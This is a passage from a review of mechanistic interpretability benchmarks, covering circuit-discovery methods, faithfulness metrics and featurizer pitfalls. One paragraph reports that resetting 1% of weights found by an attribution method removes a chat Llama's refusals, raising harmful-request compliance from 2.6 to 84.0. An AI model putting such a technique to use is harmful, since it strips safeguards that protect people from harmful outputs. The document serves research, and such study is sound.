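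A team led by Yaniv Nikankin kept the usual edge scores and changed how it chose a circuit from them. An edge can help the right answer on some prompts and hurt it on others. The team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It would discard an edge with scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 but keep one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The team also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges that help the right answer, and filled the rest with the edges with the largest effects in either direction.

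The third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored whole routes from input to output in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper. Patching an edge disturbs every route that uses it, so they found a way to change only what travels along a single route. On indirect object identification (IOI), their CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour, was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen.

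The table compares the filtering method and the best ensemble with EAP-IG-inputs, the strongest baseline. Lower is better for CMD and higher is better for CPR, which rewards circuits that favour the right answer. A dash means the team has no result.

| Task and model | CMD: baseline | CMD: filtering | CMD: ensemble | CPR: baseline | CPR: filtering | CPR: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.43 |
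| IOI, Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | 3.20 | 3.01 | – |
| IOI, Llama | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 2.08 | 2.39 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | 0.99 | 1.04 | – |
| Colours, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| Colours, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.07 | – | 1.64 | 1.70 | – |
| Colours, Llama | 0.14 | 0.45 | – | 1.05 | 1.22 | – |
| Easy science, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | 1.53 | 1.63 | – |
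| Easy science, Llama | 0.11 | – | – | 1.04 | – | – |
| Hard science, Llama | 0.22 | – | – | 0.98 | – | – |

Filtering raised CPR by between 2% and 16% in seven of the nine cases with filtering results. Its CMD was better than the baseline's in three cases, equal in three and worse in three, including a much worse score on the colour questions in Llama. There was little room to improve CMD, because the baseline already scored 0.04 or less in six of the eleven cases. There was more room on the science questions in Llama, but no team has a result for them.

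The ensemble raised CPR in all three of its cases. For IOI, however, the rise from 1.85 to 2.43 mostly means that the circuits exaggerate the right answer's lead even more than before. The ensemble's better CMD on the colour questions was measured on only 50 questions. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, since the best method depends on which score is used.

Their results include CMD scores from five circuit methods, covering 21 of the 55 possible combinations of method, ordinary model and task. Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams may have run short of computing power. More seriously, none of the five methods has a score on MIB's one known circuit. Brunello and colleagues say their method recovers the IOI circuit previously reported in GPT-2, but Gupta and colleagues showed that this circuit is much less reliable for checking methods than one built into a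 model.

The causal variable team, led by Lea Hirlimann, built two featurizers that extend distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a variable by rotating the network's internal vector. One also passes the coordinates through a curved function, and the other adds a small neural network during training. The simpler one raised average accuracy in Llama from 58% to 70% for a city's country, from 75% to 84% for its continent and from 63% to 72% for its language. With 1,000 test examples, gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on the colour questions were at most four points, which could easily be due to chance with 50 questions. Neither featurizer has a result for Gemma.

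On the carry in addition, the simpler featurizer scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. This is mildly reassuring, because a featurizer that could find any variable, even one the model doesn't use, should have scored higher. But there is no carry result for the more flexible featurizer, and Arad and colleagues warn that such featurizers can find variables the model doesn't use.

### New methods in 2026

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP on MIB. RelP works like EAP but calculates the gradient differently, so that the credit it gives to the parts of a network adds up to the output. Ordinary gradients can give too much credit where a network multiplies two values that depend on the same input. For example, if both values equal the input *x*, their product is *x*². When *x* is 3, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, and multiplying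 this by 3 gives a credit of 18, twice the output. RelP therefore halves the gradient at such points.

In the paper's MIB results, which cover only Llama, RelP ties with plain EAP at an average CMD of 0.08, slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG-inputs. The paper nevertheless describes RelP as the best attribution method on MIB.

The largest jump in benchmark scores came from Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), which learns a score for each component by trial and error. At every step it picks a random number *k* of components to keep, replaces part of each component's original value with its value from the second prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Components with higher scores keep more of their original values. For example, three components that score 2, 0 and −2 keep 71%, 25% and 4% of their original values when *k* is 1, and 96%, 75% and 29% when *k* is 2. The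 shares always add up to *k*, and each grows with *k*, so a single run ranks the components for circuits of every size.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, report that MAttr took first place on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. An average of 5.6 means very large overshoot, and they criticise CPR for rewarding overshoot and for depending mainly on large circuits. They propose another score, which gives small circuits more weight and measures only how often a circuit prefers the right answer. On that score, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients, an older method, for some types of component and slightly behind for others.

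A practical test offers better evidence for MAttr. Arora, Acharya and colleagues used it to find which weights make a chat version of Llama refuse harmful requests. They reset 1% of the weights to their values from before the chat training. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, the model's score rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on school mathematics fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Nobody knows the true mechanism of refusal, but MAttr clearly found a small set of weights that affects refusal much more than mathematics.

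JuntaLearner, from October 2026, deals with components that back each other up. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output in the IOI task, and backup heads take over if the main ones fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that patching the main heads had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, because the backups compensated for the loss of the main heads. When they also held some later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups. JuntaLearner applies the same idea on a larger scale, patching sets of heads together, from large sets to smaller ones, to learn which heads matter most.

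Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared one untuned run of JuntaLearner with MAttr's published circuits on MIB's twelve combinations of model and task. Their totals imply an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random rankings of edges score around 0.7, so MAttr, which leads on one of MIB's official scores, appears to do worse than chance on the other. However, these circuits consist of whole nodes, while MAttr's leaderboard record is for edges. MAttr's faithfulness also rose earlier as the circuits grew, so JuntaLearner isn't better in every respect. Both methods' CMD scores are worse than that of EAP-IG-inputs, which averages about 0.07 in the table above but has the advantage of choosing individual edges.

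JuntaLearner's main tests measured how much a model's performance falls when researchers patch the circuit itself. Across 15 combinations of model and task, it scored 0.65 with one configuration per model, while patching one head at a time scored 0.64. The latter had scored only 0.56 when the researchers ranked heads by the size of their effect and ignored its direction, so accounting for direction improved the score more than switching to JuntaLearner did. But JuntaLearner is much faster on large models, taking about 15 minutes instead of 97 on Llama's slowest task.

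All the MIB results in these three papers come from the ordinary models. MAttr gave high ranks to two attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to arithmetic in Llama. This is encouraging, but it only shows agreement with another finding about the same model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that none of the rankings they compared is ground truth. Tan and colleagues scored about 0.95 in 2026 at recovering built-in circuits, but they did so on InterpBench's small networks rather than MIB.

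### Has the benchmark changed what researchers do?

MIB has given researchers common tasks and a common circuit format, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could easily test a rival's published circuits within weeks. Using MIB has also quickly revealed its faults. The MAttr and JuntaLearner papers both object that its scores give too much weight to large circuits, and both propose replacement scores that measure circuit size on a logarithmic scale. If other researchers adopt one of these, the next round of comparisons should be more informative.

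There is less sign of the steady accumulation that Liberman described in speech recognition. None of the three 2026 papers tests its method directly against the ensembles or the filtering from the 2025 contest. The RelP paper took its baseline scores from the original MIB paper, and the MAttr paper retuned a set of older methods. It is still unknown whether MAttr's ranking would improve with Nikankin's filtering.

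Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest case where a benchmark result might have changed practice. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were generally no better than a network's own dimensions for locating a known variable. Some researchers have since turned back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the circuit that Llama uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons instead of the neurons inside them. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger.

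But this evidence comes from a separate test of grammar. The paper uses MIB only in an appendix, to compare RelP with other attribution methods. To support its claims about the weaknesses of SAEs, it cites other studies, including some in which methods trained with labels did better. The case against SAEs would therefore look much the same without MIB. Researchers have not abandoned SAEs either, since the MAttr paper includes SAE features among the components it ranks and suggests using its technique to train new SAEs.

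### AI agents as contestants

A contest with four teams would once have been far too small to produce the gradual improvement that shared tasks produced elsewhere. This may change now that one team can use AI agents to try a very large number of ideas.

The JuntaLearner researchers used coding agents based on Claude and GPT-6 Astra to fix code and run experiments, and approved every run themselves. They trained 572 configurations, using statistical models to suggest which to try next. But the idea for the method came from people, and the search mostly aimed to improve the researchers' own scores rather than MIB's.

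AI has probably contributed more to a contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write programs that examine the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of its neurons. Many entrants in the warm-up round appear to have used language models to help write their programs. The best entries combined a method that ARC had already published with small trained networks. Incremental improvements of this sort used to need many teams. The task suits automation because a program can check each estimate numerically, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation is right.

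Agents could do the same for circuit discovery, but they would also find the weaknesses of a scoring rule sooner. AIcrowd's rules guard against one kind of weakness by basing the prizes on a final run on unseen networks. MIB's organisers could likewise generate new prompts for every round. That would catch methods that had adapted to the old prompts, but not methods that win by exaggerating the right answer's lead.

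## Can a score rise without the mechanism being recovered?

Most of the new scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) measure either faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy. Both can rise even when a method has discovered nothing new about the network. Faithfulness may rise because a circuit happens to suit the values that researchers substitute for the rest of the network, and interchange intervention accuracy may rise because the featurizer computes the expected answer itself. Even without these faults, several incompatible accounts of one network can all get perfect scores.

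### When the worse circuit scores higher

The components inside a circuit normally take some of their inputs from outside it, so the ablation used to measure faithfulness changes those inputs. Suppose a component in the circuit adds two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One input, *a*, comes from inside the circuit. The other comes from an outside component that outputs 1 on every prompt, so in the full network the circuit component passes on *a*. If a researcher replaces the outside value with 0, the output when *a* is 1 falls from 1 to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Replacing the outside value with its average, which is 1, would leave the output unchanged.

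Geng and colleagues call this change *context distortion*. In an October 2026 study, they tested whether it can make the worse of two circuits score higher. They used ten InterpBench networks with built-in circuits, and four tasks, such as indirect object identification (IOI), for which people had found circuits by hand in ordinary models. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the network's behaviour.

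Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's on 100 prompts. The yardstick was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full network, even if that answer was wrong. One task, which asks for a year later than a given year, counted valid answers instead. For the yardstick, they always replaced values outside the circuit with values from other prompts. For faithfulness, they also tried averages and zeros. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with higher faithfulness did worse on the yardstick.

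Geng and colleagues first made rival circuits without a discovery method, by swapping edges or heads in and out of the known circuits. When the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs of rival circuits in the ordinary models, and between 0.7% and 16.3% in the InterpBench networks. They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. The table gives the percentage of pairs misranked for each kind of replacement value.

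| Method | Ordinary models, other prompts | Ordinary models, averages | Ordinary models, zeros | InterpBench, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 7.2 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 2.5 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 8.4 |
| Subnetwork probing (edges) | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 16.2 |

The error rates in the first column range from 13.2% to 24.4%, but most of the errors are small. On average, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness was only one or two percentage points worse on the yardstick, and with 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap, so their count includes pairs of circuits that are practically equal, and any score will put about half of such pairs in the "wrong" order.

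The two scores also measure slightly different things. Suppose the full network gives Anna a probability of 0.55 on one prompt and 0.95 on another, with Paul getting the rest. Circuit A gives Anna 0.75 both times, so its top answer always matches the network's. Circuit B gives her 0.49 and 0.95, so its top answer differs on the first prompt. But B's probabilities are much closer to the network's, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure Geng and colleagues used) of 0.004, compared with 0.119 for A. Faithfulness ranks B higher, which counts as a misranking even though B is arguably the more accurate copy.

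Some of the errors are too large for these explanations to account for. Even with values from other prompts, the gap was at least five points in 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of edited circuits in the ordinary models, and in 1,138 of 4,787 in InterpBench. Changing the formula wouldn't remove the problem either. Geng and colleagues also scored circuits by the right answer's lead in raw output scores and in probabilities, and the worse circuit scored better under all three formulas in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits in the ordinary models.

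The most striking failures involve a known mechanism. In one InterpBench network, faithfulness with zero ablation gave the wrong ranking in 71.7% of pairs of the built-in circuit and an edited one, and the higher-scoring circuit was on average 61 points worse. The built-in circuit agrees with the network 99.89% of the time, so in most of these errors the edited circuit must have scored higher than the built-in mechanism. When values from other prompts were used instead of zeros, the error rate for the same network was 1.1% and the average loss was less than a tenth of a point. Gupta and colleagues had already found that setting values to zero disturbs some InterpBench networks. With the other two kinds of replacement, no InterpBench network had an average loss above 2.3 points in comparisons with its built-in circuit. This is somewhat reassuring about MIB's main results, which use values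 from a second prompt.

### Restoring the context

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and amounted to at least half a point. They restored a random selection of the ablated connections to their values in the full network, then measured both circuits' faithfulness again without changing either circuit. For each pair, they tried up to ten random selections at each of five sizes, from about 80% of the groups of connections down to about 5%.

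In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the connections into a single component.

The experiment shows that a small change in context can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that a more natural context favours the better circuit. If each of ten choices independently had a one-half chance of reversing the order, at least one would do so 99.9% of the time. Checking a successful choice on new prompts shows that it keeps working, but not that most choices would have worked. A stricter test would run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

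Geng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that their yardstick itself measures behaviour under ablation. A circuit can give the network's answers without containing its mechanism, so the study shows that two proxy scores disagree. The yardstick does seem to track something real, since in the IOI task, circuits with one edge replaced agreed with the network 99% of the time on average, and circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced agreed 48% of the time. Still, only a comparison with a built-in circuit can show whether a higher score means a method has found more of the mechanism. Geng and colleagues don't offer restoration as a better score, because the restored values may give a circuit information it could not have computed.

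### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers have to make several choices before they can measure faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, including which components to ablate, what to replace them with and at which token positions. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

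Some of these choices change what the test measures. Ablating a node changes the input to every later component that reads from it, whereas ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. "Interpretability in the Wild", which identified the IOI circuit in GPT-2, described the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

The score also depends on the direction of the test. A researcher can run the network on the original prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with values from a second prompt, so that information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. Or the researcher can run the network on the second prompt and insert the original values into the circuit. The second test is easier to pass, because information can leave the circuit, travel through outside edges and still help produce the right answer.

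The replacement value determines how much of the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing a component's value with its average over many IOI sentences removes whatever varies between them, such as the names, but keeps whatever they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then doesn't have to compute that fact. If the replacement value is zero instead, it may have to, and the same circuit can score much worse. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the circuit.

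*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) cites that work for the finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, which matters even more for leaderboards. If so, one method may beat another only because the organisers chose mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues found something similar for individual circuits. On the task about years, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros, although the circuits were the same. No type of replacement always had the lowest error rate. When edited circuits were compared with the one found by hand, the error rate on IOI was 33.9% with averages and 3.9% with zeros, while on the task about years it was 1.7% with averages and 55.6% with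 zeros.

MIB fixes the ablation and the prompts, which makes its scores comparable but doesn't show that the organisers chose the right test. Seth and colleagues respond by reporting several checks instead of one number. Their software varies the ablation, reruns circuit discovery on resampled data, rewords the prompts, compares the circuit with random circuits of equal size, and tests it on a related task.

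Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter remedy, which is to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for every value the components outside the circuit could take across a continuous range of inputs. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and run verification software, which can prove that no input in a range breaks a given property. They report that circuits chosen in the usual way, by testing samples, stopped being faithful after even tiny changes. If a circuit has such a proof, its score can't be due to a lucky replacement value within that range. But each check can take a lot of computation, and they tested the method on image networks that are standard in verification research, not on language models.

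### A featurizer that can match any algorithm

Causal variable methods have a different weakness, which is that the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated a featurizer can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, every network that performs a task correctly matches every algorithm for that task, given some fairly mild assumptions:

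- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same internal vector in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for an untrained transformer, if its values have unlimited precision.
- In every layer, each possible output has some internal vector that would lead to it.
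- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof constructs a featurizer in which every coordinate takes a different value on every possible input, since there are enough real numbers to allow this. Each coordinate can therefore identify the whole input, not just one feature of it. In the earlier test for a carry, where 17 + 25 is the base input and 30 + 47 is the second input, the coordinate labelled "carry" can identify the entire input 30 + 47, and each of the other coordinates can identify 17 + 25.

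Copying the carry coordinate from the second run into the first produces a combination that never occurs in normal use. The featurizer still has to convert this combination into neuron values, but the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't restrict which ones. The proof uses values that make the network output 32, the output the carry algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such values exist, and there are enough of them to give every combination different values. Repeating this layer by layer gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

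The featurizer in this proof is a lookup table that already contains the answers. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 inputs and almost 100 million ways to take the carry coordinate from one input and the remaining coordinates from another. The table has an entry for each. Someone could build another table for the Fourier method, so we couldn't tell from a perfect score which method the network uses.

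A proof that such a featurizer exists does not show that training would find it. To test whether it would, Sutter and colleagues trained flexible featurizers built from invertible neural networks and compared them with the rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses.

In their first task, the network received two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether both pairs contained equal values or both contained unequal values. With rotations, the variables for whether each pair was equal were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network had already combined them. With a flexible featurizer, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible featurizer still scored over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network.

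The second task was IOI, in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the two names. Flexible featurizers reached 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model has learned nothing about names or sentences, so the featurizer must have supplied the algorithm. Flexible featurizers could also align the two smallest models with the algorithm after training, even though those models still could not do the task.

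The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point. Featurizers with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that the rotations' scores reflected something about the model, while the eight-layer featurizer's scores mostly reflected its own ability. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a rotation may contribute part of the answer.

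In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried to fit an algorithm that copies the first input into a variable and calculates the answer from there. All the featurizers scored about 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect one should exist. The researchers suspect that their featurizer was too small. In practice, then, a featurizer of limited size can't fit every algorithm, but the risk of a high score without the mechanism being recovered grows with the featurizer's flexibility.

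### Limits on the featurizer and tests on new data

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues think this is reasonable when a researcher has reason to believe that the network stores the variable along straight directions. Like the theorem about disentangled representations, theirs makes success depend on an assumption about the data or the network. If the variable is not stored along straight directions, a rotation will miss it even though it is there. They cite evidence of curved storage, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly and language models that place the days of the week around a circle. The circle may be less of a problem than it seems, because it lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane with two coordinates.

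Swapping values in rotated coordinates can also mislead. Suppose neuron *a* is 0 for one name and 1 for another, but no later component reads it. Neuron *b* is always 0 in normal use, but the answer would change if it rose. A researcher uses the coordinates *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and assumes the first holds the name. Both coordinates are 0 on the base input, where the neurons are (0, 0), and 1 on the second input, where the neurons are (1, 0). Swapping only the first coordinate into the base run gives coordinates of (1, 0), which convert back to neuron values of (0.5, 0.5). The swap has raised *b*, so the answer may change as predicted, even though neither neuron normally carries the name to the output.

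Sutter and colleagues discuss a 2024 paper by Makelov and others that demonstrated such illusions, and a reply arguing that the illusions may be artefacts of particular testing methods. The two sides disagree partly about what should count as a cause. But if a swap creates a state that never occurs in normal use, its success is poor evidence about what the network normally does.

Testing on new material is more promising. Sutter and colleagues' flexible featurizer did well on unseen IOI sentences when the names in them had appeared in training, but poorly when the names were new. MIB's private IOI sentences use new names, so they should expose a featurizer that has memorised the old ones. This safeguard is useful for entries such as the 2025 contest entry that passed its coordinates through a curved function. New material is harder to find in arithmetic because there are no unused digits,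 but organisers can hold back some digit combinations.

A third option is to measure how much the featurizer can do on its own. Researchers faced a similar problem with *probes*, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's internal vectors. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the vectors. Some researchers measured how easily a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others reported its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over probe complexity was never settled, and they expect featurizers to face the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

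Benchmark organisers could at least run every entry on an untrained copy of each model. If a featurizer scores 100% there, its score on the trained model is little evidence that it recovered a mechanism. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained score would be too crude, however. In the smallest Pythia models, flexible featurizers scored lower after training than before, but this does not mean that training removed a mechanism.

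### One behaviour, several circuits

Even a method that is faithful under every ablation and uses only rotations can return just one of many equally good answers. Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this problem with the small XOR network, which had 85 perfect circuits and many interpretations of each. They relate this problem to *identifiability* in statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of values for its unknowns.

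The XOR network failed this test whether the search began with circuits or with proposed algorithms. Each search used the criteria that researchers normally use, and the scores were perfect, so a better search would not have reduced the number of answers.

Some competing interpretations of a network differ in little more than labels. Suppose one neuron is high when at least one input is 1, and another is high when both inputs are 1. If "high" means 1, the neurons compute OR and AND, and XOR is "OR but not AND". If "high" means 0 for the first neuron, that neuron computes NOR, and XOR is "neither NOR nor AND". Hardly anyone would care which interpretation a method reported. The difference matters more when two interpretations place the same variable in different neurons, because they imply different effects from changing one of those neurons.

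A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how rival circuits can arise. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components that compute

*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and 0.

The network combines all six with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, and so do the two copies of *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, so the output is always *x*₂. The first component alone is therefore a perfect circuit. Each of the four pairs made of one *x*₁ component and one *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ component is also a perfect circuit. Removing any component from any of these five circuits breaks it.

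A common response is to prefer the smallest circuit, which here is the first component. But a method that tries removing one component at a time can miss it. The first three components together also form a perfect circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it, so the method could stop there, even though the two copies of *x*₁ could be removed together without breaking it. The smallest circuit also may not be the best description of the network, because every component except the last affects the output, and most of these effects happen to cancel.

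There is some evidence of the same problem in larger models. Chen and colleagues penalised overlap while searching for circuits, and argue that a single task in a language model can have several faithful circuits with different structures (cited in Sheng and Fu, 2026, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*).

### How much circuits vary

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much a circuit changes from one example to the next. They used five language models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and the colour questions from MIB. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

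When the components were attention heads and whole multilayer perceptrons, scored with EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. When the components were individual neurons, it covered only 3.9%. The coarser circuits were stable partly because they were much the same for every task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. These circuits consisted largely of perceptrons that many tasks need. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they changed too much between examples to describe a task as a whole.

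The choice of method made a large difference too. Li and Subramani compared the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP using the *Jaccard index*, which divides the number of components two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 10 components that share four have an index of 4/16, or 0.25. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

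Even comparing two circuits can produce a false result. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared the circuits of an ordinary transformer with those of one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. The circuits' groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance. Their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a great deal, but many heads had tied scores. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule, the overlap fell sharply. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head, can inflate the overlap by selecting the same tied heads in both networks.

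Other findings from these studies held up better. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model, the circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained some components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Ablating these components made the model worse at combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on single rules. Seth and colleagues also report that EAP and its variants find very similar circuits when researchers resample the data, although such consistency within a method doesn't guarantee agreement with other methods.

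When two methods find different circuits in the same model, there may be several right answers, or one or both methods may be wrong. In an ordinary model, the overlap between the circuits is not enough to tell which. Running EAP-IG and RelP on networks with built-in circuits would help. If both methods recovered the known circuits, their disagreement on language models would be stronger evidence of several valid answers. If only one did, an error in the other would be the likelier explanation.

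### Does a built-in mechanism have only one description?

This test assumes that a network with a built-in mechanism has one right answer, which is roughly true for the mechanism's location. If somebody chose the first component of Hadad and colleagues' toy network as its mechanism, they could apply InterpBench's strict training, which penalises outside components that affect the answer. Swapping the value of a component that copies *x*₁ would often change the answer, so training would push that component towards a constant, and likewise for the other outside components that matter. The four alternative pairs would then stop working. The makers of such networks therefore train them until most circuits other than the chosen one no longer describe them.

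Geng and colleagues found that even a known mechanism can correspond to quite different lists of edges. InterpBench specifies which nodes are in each circuit. To test these circuits edge by edge, they had to keep every outgoing edge of those nodes, because keeping only the edges listed in the answer could change what the circuit computed. In one network, this turned 30 edges into 587. Both lists describe the same mechanism, but a method that found exactly the 30 edges would miss most of the 587. Geng and colleagues left out one IOI network because they couldn't settle how to convert its circuit to edges. MIB's only known circuit also comes from an InterpBench network for IOI, so MIB's organisers should state which edges count as correct and why.

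Other circuits of the same size can also reproduce the network's answers at least as well as the built-in one. On average, EAP-IG's circuits equalled or beat the built-in circuit on Geng and colleagues' measure in all ten InterpBench networks. In one, the built-in circuit agreed with the network on 97.33% of answers, while EAP-IG's circuits averaged 99.79%. With so many edges allowed, EAP-IG's circuits could include the important parts of the built-in mechanism, with the remaining edges correcting small errors, so they may not be rival mechanisms. Checking which of the known edges they contain could settle the question, which agreement alone can't do.

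Strict training leaves more freedom inside each component, because it does not control how a node calculates its value. A perceptron that outputs 3*x* + 2 might multiply and add, or it might look up the answer for each *x*. Both descriptions fit the ground truth, which specifies only what the node computes.

A built-in mechanism is therefore a true description of a network at one level of detail, and there may be other true descriptions. A benchmark can allow for this by scoring predictions as well as lists of edges. Entrants would predict the network's output after interventions they had not seen, so two accounts that differ only in labels would get the same score. Organisers could also count how many explanations fit, by training a network as small as the XOR one to follow a chosen algorithm and repeating Méloux and colleagues' exhaustive search on it. If the search found only one circuit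 and one algorithm, the answer key would be unique for that network. If it found hundreds, the scoring rule would have to accept them all.

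## Do results carry over to ordinary networks?

Researchers test methods on networks with built-in mechanisms to learn which methods they can trust on networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. This works only if the methods that do well on purpose-built networks also do well on ordinary ones, such as the language models people use.

### Realism or a known answer

Anyone who builds a test network has to give up either some realism or some certainty about which algorithm the network uses. A network trained realistically may not learn the algorithm its builders expected. For example, the transformer in Casper's second puzzle was trained on labels generated by a secret rule, but it mostly memorised the pattern.

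If benchmark makers instead train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, they know which algorithm it uses. But the training may produce an unusual network, and the algorithm may be one that no ordinary network would use. InterpBench has made more progress on the first problem than on the second. Its networks' weights are close in size to those of ordinary networks, but its networks follow short programs with definite steps, whereas Llama seems to do arithmetic with many overlapping rules of thumb.

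A team that only tries to raise its score on networks with built-in mechanisms may just be adapting its method to how those networks were made, as happened with simulated data in causal discovery.

Some people who build such networks reply that they can narrow the gap between them and ordinary networks. Because the answer is known, they only have to worry about whether the test network is realistic enough, and they can keep making it more realistic. When a method does badly on a circuit that people found by hand in GPT-2, the circuit itself may be wrong. A built-in circuit is known to be right, so researchers can look for what in the network caused the failure and build another network without it. For example, edge attribution patching (EAP) may have done badly on InterpBench because the networks had very small gradients. Researchers could check this by stopping the training before the networks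 reach perfect scores.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that the makers can tell which features of an ordinary network matter. DREAM's organisers did not know that the form of their noise would determine the winner until they changed it. The makers of test networks will probably discover what they left out only by comparing results with those from ordinary networks.

### What is known about transfer

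The obvious test is to rank the same methods on networks with built-in mechanisms and on ordinary networks, then compare the rankings. Nobody seems to have published such a test for methods that find circuits or causal variables. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) comes closest. Its ranking on the one network with a known circuit agreed moderately well with the rankings on Qwen but hardly at all with the ranking on GPT-2. One network with a built-in mechanism is too few to establish whether rankings carry over.

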